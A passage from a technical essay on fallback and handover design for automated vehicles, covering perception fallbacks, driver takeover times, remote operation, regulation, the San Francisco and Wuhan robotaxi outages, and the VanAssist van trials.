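"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. The model takes "safe zone free" as an input and cannot check it. If the laser scanner misses a bollard, mode control will stay in full autonomy, as the model specifies, while the van drives into it. The model also leaves out the tyres and road surface, so it cannot show whether the "emergency stop" mode would stop the van in time. Neither rule restricts where the van stops, so stopping on a level crossing would satisfy both.

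The assumption about delays is also incomplete. At 20 km/h, a sensor delay of 0.2 seconds adds 1.1 metres to the distance the van needs. Delay on the data link affects the release of the brakes. If the operator's picture is half a second old, a child running at 3 metres per second is 1.5 metres from where the screen shows them, and the operator's command then takes time to reach the van. In *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), a concept for remote driving, the vehicle stops by itself if it loses the network completely or detects a risk of collision. This covers a lost connection, but the system also needs a limit on how old the picture may be when the connection is slow.

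### Three fallbacks for perception

The 2026 version of the cage tries to avoid stopping the car at every alarm by responding in stages, each of which gives up some of the car's normal function. It first excludes a perception model that disagrees with the others, then switches to a rule-based method using laser points, and finally carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Excluding a model reduces redundancy. If the car started with three models, the remaining two can't produce a majority when they disagree, and after another exclusion there is nothing left to compare. The car may also lose an ability that depends on one sensor. Without its camera model, for example, it can't read the colour of a traffic light. Designers also need a rule for readmitting a model, because otherwise one brief disagreement would leave the car without that model for the rest of the journey.

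The car loses much more capability when it switches to the rule-based method. Aslam and colleagues describe what remains as "a safe, core awareness" of the surroundings. The car can still roughly locate solid objects, but it can't recognise traffic lights, signs or a police officer's gestures. Distant objects return few laser points, so the car should also slow down to suit its shorter detection range. An object that fits none of the method's fixed shapes should stay on the list as an obstacle, because discarding it would be dangerous in the very scenes the fallback is meant to handle.

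The planner, which chooses the car's path, normally receives object lists from learned models. After the switch it receives rectangles and cylinders, perhaps with different errors and a shorter range. Unless engineers have tested the planner with these lists, the switch puts it outside its own tested conditions.

Rule-based software is predictable in that the same input always produces the same output, but that output can still be wrong. In heavy snow, for example, a camera image may look unfamiliar and trigger the switch, while the laser scanner receives reflections from snowflakes that the clustering method groups into false obstacles. The snow has then disabled both the main system and its replacement. The anomaly monitor gives no warning of this because it compares the scene with the learned models' training data, and a scene that differs from that data may be easier or harder for the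 laser method.

The fallback therefore needs its own check, such as the count of road reflections suggested earlier for the delivery van's scanner. If that check fails too, the car needs a last action that depends on as little fresh information as possible. As in the stored plans of Abate and colleagues, the car could keep calculating a path to a safe stop while perception is still reliable, then follow the latest one if everything else fails. With the braking figures used above, a stop from 50 km/h takes a little over three seconds. Much can change in that time, but stopping this way is still better than steering indefinitely with untrusted perception.

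In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car abandons its journey and stops. In the simplest version it brakes in its lane, which requires little perception but may leave it in a dangerous place. To reach the side of the road, it has to detect where the lane ends and whether anyone is beside or behind it. Reaching a safer place to stop therefore relies more on the abilities that the alarm has called into question.

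The 2026 vehicle tests skipped the first two steps, and an alarm from either monitor led straight to an emergency stop.

### Depot, motorway, aircraft

Whether a vehicle should stop depends mostly on where it is. In a depot, an unnecessary stop delays a delivery van by only a few minutes, and a member of staff can walk over to it. Even frequent false alarms are tolerable there, and the van has little reason to keep driving when its perception is doubtful.

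On a motorway, Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking without an obstacle "clearly unacceptable". Let *r* be the risk per second of driving on with degraded perception, *T* the time needed to reach a safe place, *q* the risk per second of standing in the lane, and *D* the time until help arrives. Ignoring the risk of the braking itself, driving on is safer if

*rT* < *qD*.

If the next exit is one minute away and the car would otherwise stand in its lane for 20 minutes, driving on is safer as long as each second of driving is less than 20 times as dangerous as a second of standing still. These times are invented, and a car that has lost all perception would easily exceed that ratio. Estimating *r* is difficult because it requires evidence about how the fallback performs in situations that the main system couldn't handle.

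Aniculaesei and colleagues suggest using a remote operator on motorways. In their 2025 example, a broken-down car with its hazard lights on partly blocks a lane of a German motorway. The operator watches data from the automated car and from roadside sensors, temporarily reduces the car's speed while it passes, and then restores full autonomy. This avoids a stop only if the warning comes early enough. At 100 km/h, the braking assumptions used so far give a stopping distance of about 91 metres. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene and act, the car covers another 278 metres, so the operator must receive the information while the car is still about 370 metres from the obstacle. That probably explains the need for roadside sensors. If the information arrives later, the obstacle enters the safe zone before the operator can act, and the cage brakes.

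A fixed-wing aircraft cannot safely stop in the air, so its fallback must keep it flying. This is why the 777's secondary controller must be able to control the aircraft and Auto GCAS ends a dive by pulling up. A small drone can hover or land, but only while its battery lasts, and landing also requires a suitable site below.

Another approach, taken from aviation rules, is to limit in advance the harm a failure can cause. Schirmer and colleagues describe a drone that fails and falls to the ground about once every thousand hours. The drone isn't safe by certification standards, but operating it may be safe if it flies only over unpopulated areas. A monitor can then enforce the permitted area, so that a fall is an acceptable last resort. Road vehicles could similarly choose routes with frequent places to stop.

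### What developers say they do

In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers how their systems handle violations and errors. Thirty-four people answered this question, and each could choose several responses.

| Response to a violation or error | Share |
|---|---|
| Notify a human operator | 30% |
| Hand control to a human operator | 20% |
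| Take an autonomous action | 16% |
| Respond autonomously and adapt the mission | 14% |
| Treat it like a system failure | 14% |
| Take control away from the human operator | 3% |

The paper describes these figures as percentages of respondents, but they are more likely percentages of all answers, because they add up to almost 100% and people could choose more than one response. If so, half of the answers involved informing a person or giving them control.

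The survey's data are also older than its publication date, since the developers answered it between April and June 2019. The space industry was the most common among all respondents, at 40%, while the car industry accounted for only 9%. Only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. The alarms were often simpler than those of an anomaly monitor. The most common way to monitor a component during operation was to check whether variables stayed within their expected ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%). Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out how practice has changed.

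## How is control returned to a person in the vehicle?

In an SAE level 3 car, the driver may have been reading just before having to take over. The monitor has to detect a problem, and the system has to decide to alert the driver. The driver then has to notice the alert, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response, and get hands and feet to the controls. After first moving the wheel or brake, the driver needs a little longer to steady the car.

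Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a hazard 150 metres ahead, which it will reach in 5.4 seconds. If the monitor needs half a second to confirm the alarm, the driver has a time budget of 4.9 seconds. The time budget is the time between the request to take over and the point at which the automation reaches its limit.

A driver who takes 2.7 seconds, about the average in experiments, presses the brake 61 metres from the hazard. Under the braking assumptions used so far, the car needs 91 metres to stop, so it hits the hazard at about 63 km/h. Harder braking, at 8 metres per second squared, would reduce the impact speed to about 18 km/h. The driver could also steer around the hazard, but only after checking that the next lane is free.

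### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, each for a different condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than this standard deviation suggests, because it describes the spread of averages. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no need to hurry.

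Many of the studies compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | +0.29 s |
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
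| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |

The figures for closed eyes, sound or vibration, and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The large difference between holding a device and only looking at one fits other work by Zhang, in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, a 2026 simulator study, cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. Five more seconds of warning would therefore leave the driver with about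 four more seconds after taking over.

### The slowest drivers

Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends more on drivers who are unusually slow to respond than on the average driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports the means and standard deviations below, which come from experiments by Körber and others (2016) and by Li, Blythe and others (2018). The last two columns are estimates that assume a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

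| Drivers | Mean | Standard deviation | Slower than 4.9 s | Slower than 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 3% | 0.2% |
| Younger, phone conversation, dense traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s | 15% | 2% |
| Younger, reading, light traffic | 3.61 s | 1.79 s | 19% | 5% |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 31% | 8% |

All four mean times are within the example's 4.9 seconds, but nearly a third of the older readers would not have touched the controls by the time the car reached the hazard. The second and third groups have almost the same mean, but about three times as many of the readers would need more than 7 seconds. The readers may have been slower partly by choice, because their situation was not urgent.

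None of these curves apply to a driver who has fallen asleep. Experiments also tend to understate the problem, because an average takeover time leaves out anyone who never reacts.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A hand on the wheel is a poor sign that the driver is ready. According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. But a startled driver can pass both thresholds without looking in a mirror. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under time pressure or high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

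Liang and colleagues propose to set the time budget for each situation as

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and also covers errors in the prediction. In the studies compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds. At 100 km/h, a vehicle travels 240 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds, so a warning at 150 metres comes too late.

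Even 6 seconds may be too little. In eight of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended time budget for taking over was the longest or only one tested, or longer than any tested. Finding that 7 seconds works better than 4 does not show that 7 is enough. Researchers often use a budget of 7 seconds, although one of the experiments that introduced it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation.

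### Recent experiments

Experiments since 2025 mostly vary the warning time, the traffic and the driver's other task.

- *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 37 people in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds of warning, with a countdown. They were doing visual tasks and took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel.
- *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) combined three traffic densities with three levels of a memory task in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) also used nine scenarios in a Delft simulator and asked drivers to rate each takeover.
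- The 2026 study that cited the effect of extra warning used 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. Its drivers watched the road or did other things, such as reading a book they had brought. Pressing the brake immediately gave them control of both speed and steering.
- *When Context Dominates* (2026) combined two types of hazard with three task conditions, one of them a spoken memory task.

These designs are good for comparing conditions, but they probably make drivers look faster than they would be on an ordinary journey. In both Delft studies, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started, and each person took control nine times. Someone who expects a request every minute is unlikely to fall asleep or forget what the signal means. Zhang and colleagues found that a single earlier takeover made people a second faster, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months without having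 to take over.

Tests on real roads are scarce, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, much less than in simulators. These drivers were presumably trained testers watching the road, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly someone who has been allowed to look away would take over.

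### Which alarms leave enough time

The end of an approved stretch of motorway is on the map, so a car can warn the driver minutes before it leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The driver then has time to put a book away and look around. Gradual changes, such as thickening fog, may also leave enough time if the monitor tracks how close the car is to the limits of its ODD.

There is usually no such notice for an unfamiliar object, because the monitor can flag it only once the sensors detect it. The car may be able to gain time by slowing down. It takes 9 seconds to cover 150 metres at 60 km/h, compared with 5.4 seconds at 100 km/h, although braking to the lower speed uses up some of that distance.

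A violation of the safe zone is the least suitable reason for a handover. The monitor reports it when an obstacle is already about as close as the car's stopping distance, so the system has to brake immediately and involve the driver afterwards.

Takeover requests that indicated the location of the hazard did not noticeably shorten takeover times in the studies compared by Zhang and colleagues. Neither did displays at the edge of the driver's vision, such as light strips showing the state of the automation. Knowing the hazard's location may still lead to a better manoeuvre, which takeover time does not measure.

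These results are only indirect evidence about displaying a monitor's uncertainty to drivers. A display might help most as an early hint, since drivers who could anticipate a request were about half a second faster. It could also help them decide how urgently to respond. However, an anomaly score alone does not show what caused the alarm, and the vision-language models that could identify the cause are still slow.

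A warning can also come too early. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. When they look up and see an empty road, they see no reason to take over. An alarm about harmless novelty would look much the same to them, because the road may be unusual only compared with the software's training data. If the monitor produces many such alarms, the car should probably handle most of them itself, for example by slowing down, and ask the driver to take over only when the driver can see a reason or has been told one.

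### What the UN rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN commission that hosts the forum for vehicle rules (UNECE), covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while the driver does something else. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

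The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop by itself if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, the system must issue the demand when it detects the event. It has to keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least 10 seconds first unless there has been a severe failure.

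At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds, so the rule cannot mean that a driver always gets 10 seconds before the car reaches a hazard. If a collision is imminent, the system itself has to brake or swerve.

The regulation also requires the car to switch off films and other distractions on its built-in displays as soon as it issues a transition demand. This helps the driver notice the demand, but it does not affect a phone or book in the driver's hands, which national traffic law has to cover. In the meta-analysis, handheld devices delayed drivers far more than fixed ones.

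On June 24, 2026, the UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle-security company, distinguishes features that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over when asked, from those that do not. The system must verify that the fallback user is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, called a mitigated risk condition.

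One of the last amendments to the draft concerns a passage about the user's gaze towards the area relevant to driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Gaze is better evidence of readiness than a hand on the wheel, but people can look at a scene without understanding it. The new rules rely more on a safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026), so a manufacturer has to argue that its handover is safe for the drivers and roads in question. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but described them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

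The two new instruments may not take effect at the same time. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force. That may be right for the Global Technical Regulation, but January 2027 seems more likely for Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 157, which belongs to the same agreement, took about seven months to enter into force, from June 24, 2020 to January 22, 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*.

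### Can a driver who has stopped watching be the fallback?

Supporters of such systems can point out that most people in experiments take over within a few seconds, and that nobody has to rely on this because the car keeps driving after the request and stops if they don't respond. British law follows this reasoning. The joint report of the UK's law commissions, published by the Scottish Law Commission, concludes that the user does not need to monitor the road but must be receptive to a transition demand. It recommends a clear signal to several senses and enough time for the user to become aware of the situation. Part 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), defines a transition demand as a demand that the user assume control by the end of a set period.

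The objection is that the automation hands over control in conditions it cannot handle, when the driver is least prepared to deal with them. The driver may also be out of practice because the automation has done most of the recent driving.

The supporters are convincing about planned exits, where the driver can have a minute or more to take over and the car can still stop before the limit. For sudden hazards, the measured response times support the critics' case. A manufacturer that counts on the driver to prevent a collision would be relying on the part of the distribution of response times that experiments measure worst.

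A vehicle needs a sound minimal risk manoeuvre even when a driver is present. With the mean and spread measured for the younger drivers who were reading, about eight drivers in 1,000 would need more than 10 seconds to take over. If a large fleet issued 100,000 transition demands a month to drivers like them, about 800 cars a month would begin to stop by themselves, some of them in the conditions that had prompted the demand.

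## How does a remote operator take over?

A driverless vehicle has nobody on board who can take over, so its human backup is a remote operator who sees the road through the vehicle's sensors. How much the operator controls varies widely. Companies, lawyers and researchers have used the terms for remote operation inconsistently, and Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) try to settle them in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*.

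Suppose a lorry has parked in the lane, and a car can pass it only by crossing a solid line.

- In *remote supervision*, or monitoring, the operator watches the data that the car sends. The automated system keeps control.
- In *remote advice*, which SAE calls remote assistance, the operator might tell the car that the lorry won't be moving soon. The system still plans the path, steers and brakes. In a version proposed by Herzberger, Wasser and Flemisch, in *Control Centers for Maneuver-based Teleoperation of Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, the car suggests a manoeuvre, the operator approves or dismisses it, and the car carries it out.
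- In *remote driving*, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, and so controls the car.

An operator can also intervene briefly without advising or driving, for example by ordering a safe stop or releasing a stopped car.

Most American companies say that their remote operators only give advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its agents answer questions that the car sends them and don't watch cars continuously, and the car may reject their answers. Some of its US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo said in a letter to a senator that they had done so only in training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla's operators, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, the company told *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward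 J. Markey that questioned seven companies.

### A narrow street and a covered camera

The VanAssist project designed two handovers for its delivery van in detail. The first is for a street narrowed by an object such as a dustbin. Aniculaesei and colleagues assigned control and responsibility as follows.

| Step | Who controls the van | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| The van drives normally towards the bin | System | System |
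| The bin enters the safe zone; the cage stops the van and alerts the control centre | Cage, then operator | Operator |
| The operator studies the live images and permits limited autonomy | Operator | Operator |
| The van passes slowly with a smaller safe zone while the operator watches | System | System and operator |
| The van asks to return to full autonomy | System | System and operator |
| The operator sees that the path is clear and agrees | System | System |

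If the van has stopped for children playing with a ball, the operator waits until they have left and then restores full autonomy, rather than permitting a smaller zone.

In the second handover, the van is waiting for the postman when leaves cover its front camera. The image loses sharpness, the cage orders an emergency stop, and control and responsibility pass to the operator. The operator can see the leaves but can't remove them, so they ask the postman to do it. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe this as delegating responsibility to the person on the spot, although it isn't obvious how much responsibility the postman takes on, since only the operator can release the brakes. The postman clears the lens and reports back. The operator, now responsible again, checks the new image and the safe zone, then returns control and responsibility to the system.

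Before releasing the van, the operator also needs to check on camera that the postman has stepped away. A stationary van has a stopping distance of zero, so its safe zone shrinks to a constant margin, which may not reach someone standing a few metres ahead.

The control-centre display, which Aniculaesei and colleagues described in 2023, shows four facts about the selected van on the left:

- whether the camera data is valid;
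- whether the mission is inactive, active, blocked or completed;
- the current driving mode;
- whether the safe zone is free, and if not, which part of it an object occupies.

To take over a van, an operator must first transfer control rights over it to the control centre, which prevents two centres from commanding the same van. A blue rectangle in the middle of the operator's screen represents the van. The clear zone around it is green, the focus zone is orange and the laser points are black dots. The camera picture is beside this view, and the controls, a small map and a list of destinations are on the right.

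The display shows the laser points inside the zone, so the operator can see why the cage stopped the van. It helps much less when the laser scanner makes an error, because the validity flag covers only the camera. If the scanner missed an obstacle, the operator would have to notice it in the picture.

### What justifies a smaller safe zone?

In the narrow street, the operator relaxes the very condition that raised the alarm, which looks a lot like silencing a smoke detector.

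Part of the change is harmless, because a slower van needs less room to stop. If the zone shrinks no more than the stopping distance does, the van can still stop, as long as its own software enforces the lower speed.

However, limited autonomy also removes the constant margin around the clear zone. This margin allows for errors in the sensors and brakes, and for objects that start to move. The van relies instead on the operator knowing that the object is a dustbin, which cannot be determined from a count of laser points.

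The operator's supervision during the manoeuvre probably adds less than the division of responsibility suggests. Suppose the picture and the command each take a quarter of a second to transmit, and the operator reacts in one second. At 5 km/h, the van covers 2.1 metres in that time and another 0.9 while stopping. If the bin is a metre away, the operator can't prevent contact. The cage, which still checks the smaller zone, would react first. The justification therefore depends mostly on the operator's judgement before the van moves and on the limits that software still enforces. Aniculaesei and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's reconfiguration limits how well the system can assure safety.

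A remote operator's judgement can be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A monitor should therefore keep checking the vehicle's behaviour after an operator has given permission. Operators should perhaps not be able to relax some requirements, such as staying stopped for a school bus.

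### Seeing the road through a data link

Evidence on how well remote operators understand a scene is thin. The Swedish project HAVOC had 15 people test a prototype for supervising heavy vehicles, but used their input to write design guidelines. BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, has published a report on open research questions, including how well a person can do the job remotely and what skills it requires. An agent who answers occasional questions from many cars is also at a disadvantage, having not seen what happened before each question.

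In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a mobile robot under six levels of delay. They drove more slowly as delay increased, with the first clear drop in speed between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Their steering also became less accurate, even though they slowed down to compensate. The reported statistics imply only ten participants, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

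*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) used an automatic lane-keeping controller instead of a human operator to exclude the effects of human adaptation, with 30 runs for each delay setting. Delaying the video made the vehicle drift further from its path. Delaying the steering commands as well made the vehicle less stable and ended more runs early, and performance fell faster than linearly as the delay increased. A human operator might do better by slowing down, but might also overcorrect.

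In a real vehicle, the steering adds its own delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compared steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving and found delays of up to 750 milliseconds. The paper describes the system as safe below 20 km/h, but the test was too short to establish a safe speed. In 750 milliseconds, a vehicle travels 4.2 metres at 20 km/h and 10.4 metres at 50 km/h.

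The companies' figures are mostly one-way delays, so an operator's response to the video reaches the car after roughly twice as long. The senator's office reports average delays from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility, whose worst case was 500, to 300 at Motional, where commands travel back in only 80. Waymo gives medians of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If both directions are equally slow, a response from abroad reaches the car half a second after the scene it refers to, plus the agent's thinking time. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that half second.

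Such a delay would seriously handicap remote driving. It matters less for advice if the car is standing still and checks the road itself before moving. According to the senator's office, no research or federal standard has identified how much delay makes advice dangerous.

### When the connection fails

A vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without the remote link, because the event that makes it need help may also cut the connection. The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and mobile networks at the same time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A vehicle also takes time to detect a lost connection. If it waits one second for missing messages at 50 km/h, it travels 14 metres before it starts to react.

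Several companies told the senator's office that a vehicle that can't reach an operator in time seeks a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. The office points out that this assumes the vehicle can do so without guidance. A car that requests help because it can't detect the road edge may have no good way to pull over. Its designers need to make it request help while it can still stop safely.

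The fallback also has to work when many vehicles use it at once. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads in Wuhan (Reuters, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure", but it is unclear whether the data link was involved. Smy (2026) puts the local fleet at about 1,000, so roughly one car in ten stopped, and the outage lasted about two hours. No injuries were reported, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars, which were exposed because they had stopped in a traffic lane.

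### Fifty requests at once

Suppose a control centre looks after 100 vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help once every two hours. The centre receives 50 requests an hour, which take 150 minutes of work, so 2.5 operators are busy on average.

Three operators aren't enough. If requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 70% of vehicles would have to wait, and that the average wait would be about four minutes. With five operators, 13% would have to wait, and the average wait over all requests would fall to about nine seconds.

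These calculations fail when one event affects many vehicles. If 50 vehicles send requests for help at once and five operators are on duty, the operators handle them in ten rounds of three minutes. The last five vehicles wait 27 minutes for an operator, and the average wait is 13.5 minutes.

The situation is worse if the cause persists. Suppose a power cut makes every vehicle request help after every ten minutes of driving. Five operators can handle 100 requests an hour, or one per vehicle. Each hour, a vehicle would drive for ten minutes, receive help for three and wait for 47. Three more operators would cut each wait to about 25 minutes, but removing the wait would take more than 20 operators. Unless the company keeps that many on duty, it needs to make the vehicles request help less often or put fewer of them on the road.

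### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm the choice, a precaution Waymo introduced when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

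San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account. It reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Fortune (2026) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at only 800 to 1,000 cars, so the 1,500 may be a count of stoppages, with some cars stalling more than once.

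Operators may not be able to clear such a jam by handling requests from one car at a time. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to free particular cars first. An operator who sees only the car that requested help cannot tell that it should wait for the car behind it to move.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This is the right part of the problem to address, since one message to the fleet can replace hundreds of individual answers. It also removes a human check, so the company needs evidence that the cars handle these junctions well without help. Police may direct traffic by hand during a power cut. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On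 The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

In a later emergency, Waymo reduced demand in advance by cutting the number of cars on Bay Area roads before heavy rain on November 18, 2026. It also paused the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another became disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Companies can prepare this way for a storm, but not for a substation fire, which they can't predict.

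Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. If the number on duty had stayed the same until November, there would have been one agent for every 64 vehicles. Seventy agents can give each of 3,000 vehicles at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour. If 1,500 cars asked for help at once and each needed three minutes, the last would wait more than an hour.

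Whether staffing is adequate depends on the ratio of operators to vehicles, how often the cars request help, and how long each response takes. All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff intervene. At a city hearing in March, Waymo also declined to give its ratio, although it had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

### What the law asks of the supervisor

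Germany passed a law in 2021 that allows vehicles without a driver on board in areas approved in advance, with a "technical supervisor" outside the vehicle. Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this person must monitor the vehicle continuously. The duties in section 1f of the German Road Traffic Act are narrower. The supervisor must

- assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic;
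- switch off the autonomous driving function without delay when the vehicle signals the need;
- assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures required;
- contact the passengers and secure the scene when the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk state.

Most of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so one supervisor can oversee several vehicles. The law relies heavily on the vehicle's own monitoring, because a supervisor who waits for signals can't catch a problem the vehicle fails to detect. It also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk state by itself if the radio link breaks.

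Under the EU's later Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, as quoted by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, a "remote intervention operator" must not drive and the automated system must continue to perform the driving task. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for it to be regulated after the power cut, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese authorities paused new licences and barred existing operators from expanding their fleets until investigators had analysed the incident.

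The British standards body BSI (2023) adapted a definition of remote driving from the Law Commission's advice to government. Under this definition, a person who watches the road to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention is driving, even if they never touch a steering wheel. The VanAssist operator is therefore probably driving when they watch the van squeeze past a dustbin, ready to stop it. The system would still be the driver under the EU rule. The British definition fits the operator's workload better, because nobody can watch one van this closely and answer requests from others at the same time.

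## What have vehicle trials of the architecture shown?

The Clausthal group first tested the handover between a vehicle and its remote operator on a model car. For the VanAssist project, which ran from October 2018 to June 2021, they built an indoor track from black one-metre mats with road markings and drove a 1:8 scale car around it. In an eight-step parcel round, the car had to load parcels at a depot, collect the postman, drop him at the first customer and then meet him at two agreed points while he delivered on foot. It would also encounter the situations from the handover examples: a narrow street, a ball game and a covered camera.

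Aniculaesei and colleagues describe three tests from this round. In the first, an operator selected the car on the control-centre screen, switched the cage on and sent the car to its first destination. In the second, an object in the safe zone triggered an emergency stop, and in the third, leaves on the front camera triggered one. After each stop, the operator had to release the car.

These tests showed that the software components could exchange the right messages in the right order. They showed much less about sensing, because the model car's LiDAR scanned in only two dimensions and the track was indoors. The full-size vehicle had several 3D scanners, which produced far more data and more noise, and sunlight also interfered with them. The vehicle braked and steered quite differently too, so the group had to collect new driving data before they could calculate its safe zone.

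### Stopping a metre short

The full-size vehicle was PLUTO, an electric van built for the project. On a test track in Braunschweig, the group drove it towards a static obstacle and adjusted the safe zone and the LiDAR settings until the emergency stop halted the van at least 1 metre away. After they also filtered out stray laser points, PLUTO drove several laps without a needless stop.

The group's 2023 paper gives PLUTO's speed as about 5 to 20 km/h, but Aniculaesei and colleagues (2025) give it as 5 to 20 metres per second (18 to 72 km/h). The lower figures are much more likely. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a van at 72 km/h needs 50 metres to stop. The 2025 paper also says the cage requested the stop 1 metre before impact, and even at 5 metres per second the van would hit the obstacle 0.2 seconds later. Most likely, somebody copied the speeds with the wrong unit and reported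 the gap left after the van stopped as the distance at which the stop was triggered. If so, the trial is evidence only about a van travelling at up to 20 km/h, which is slow even for a residential street.

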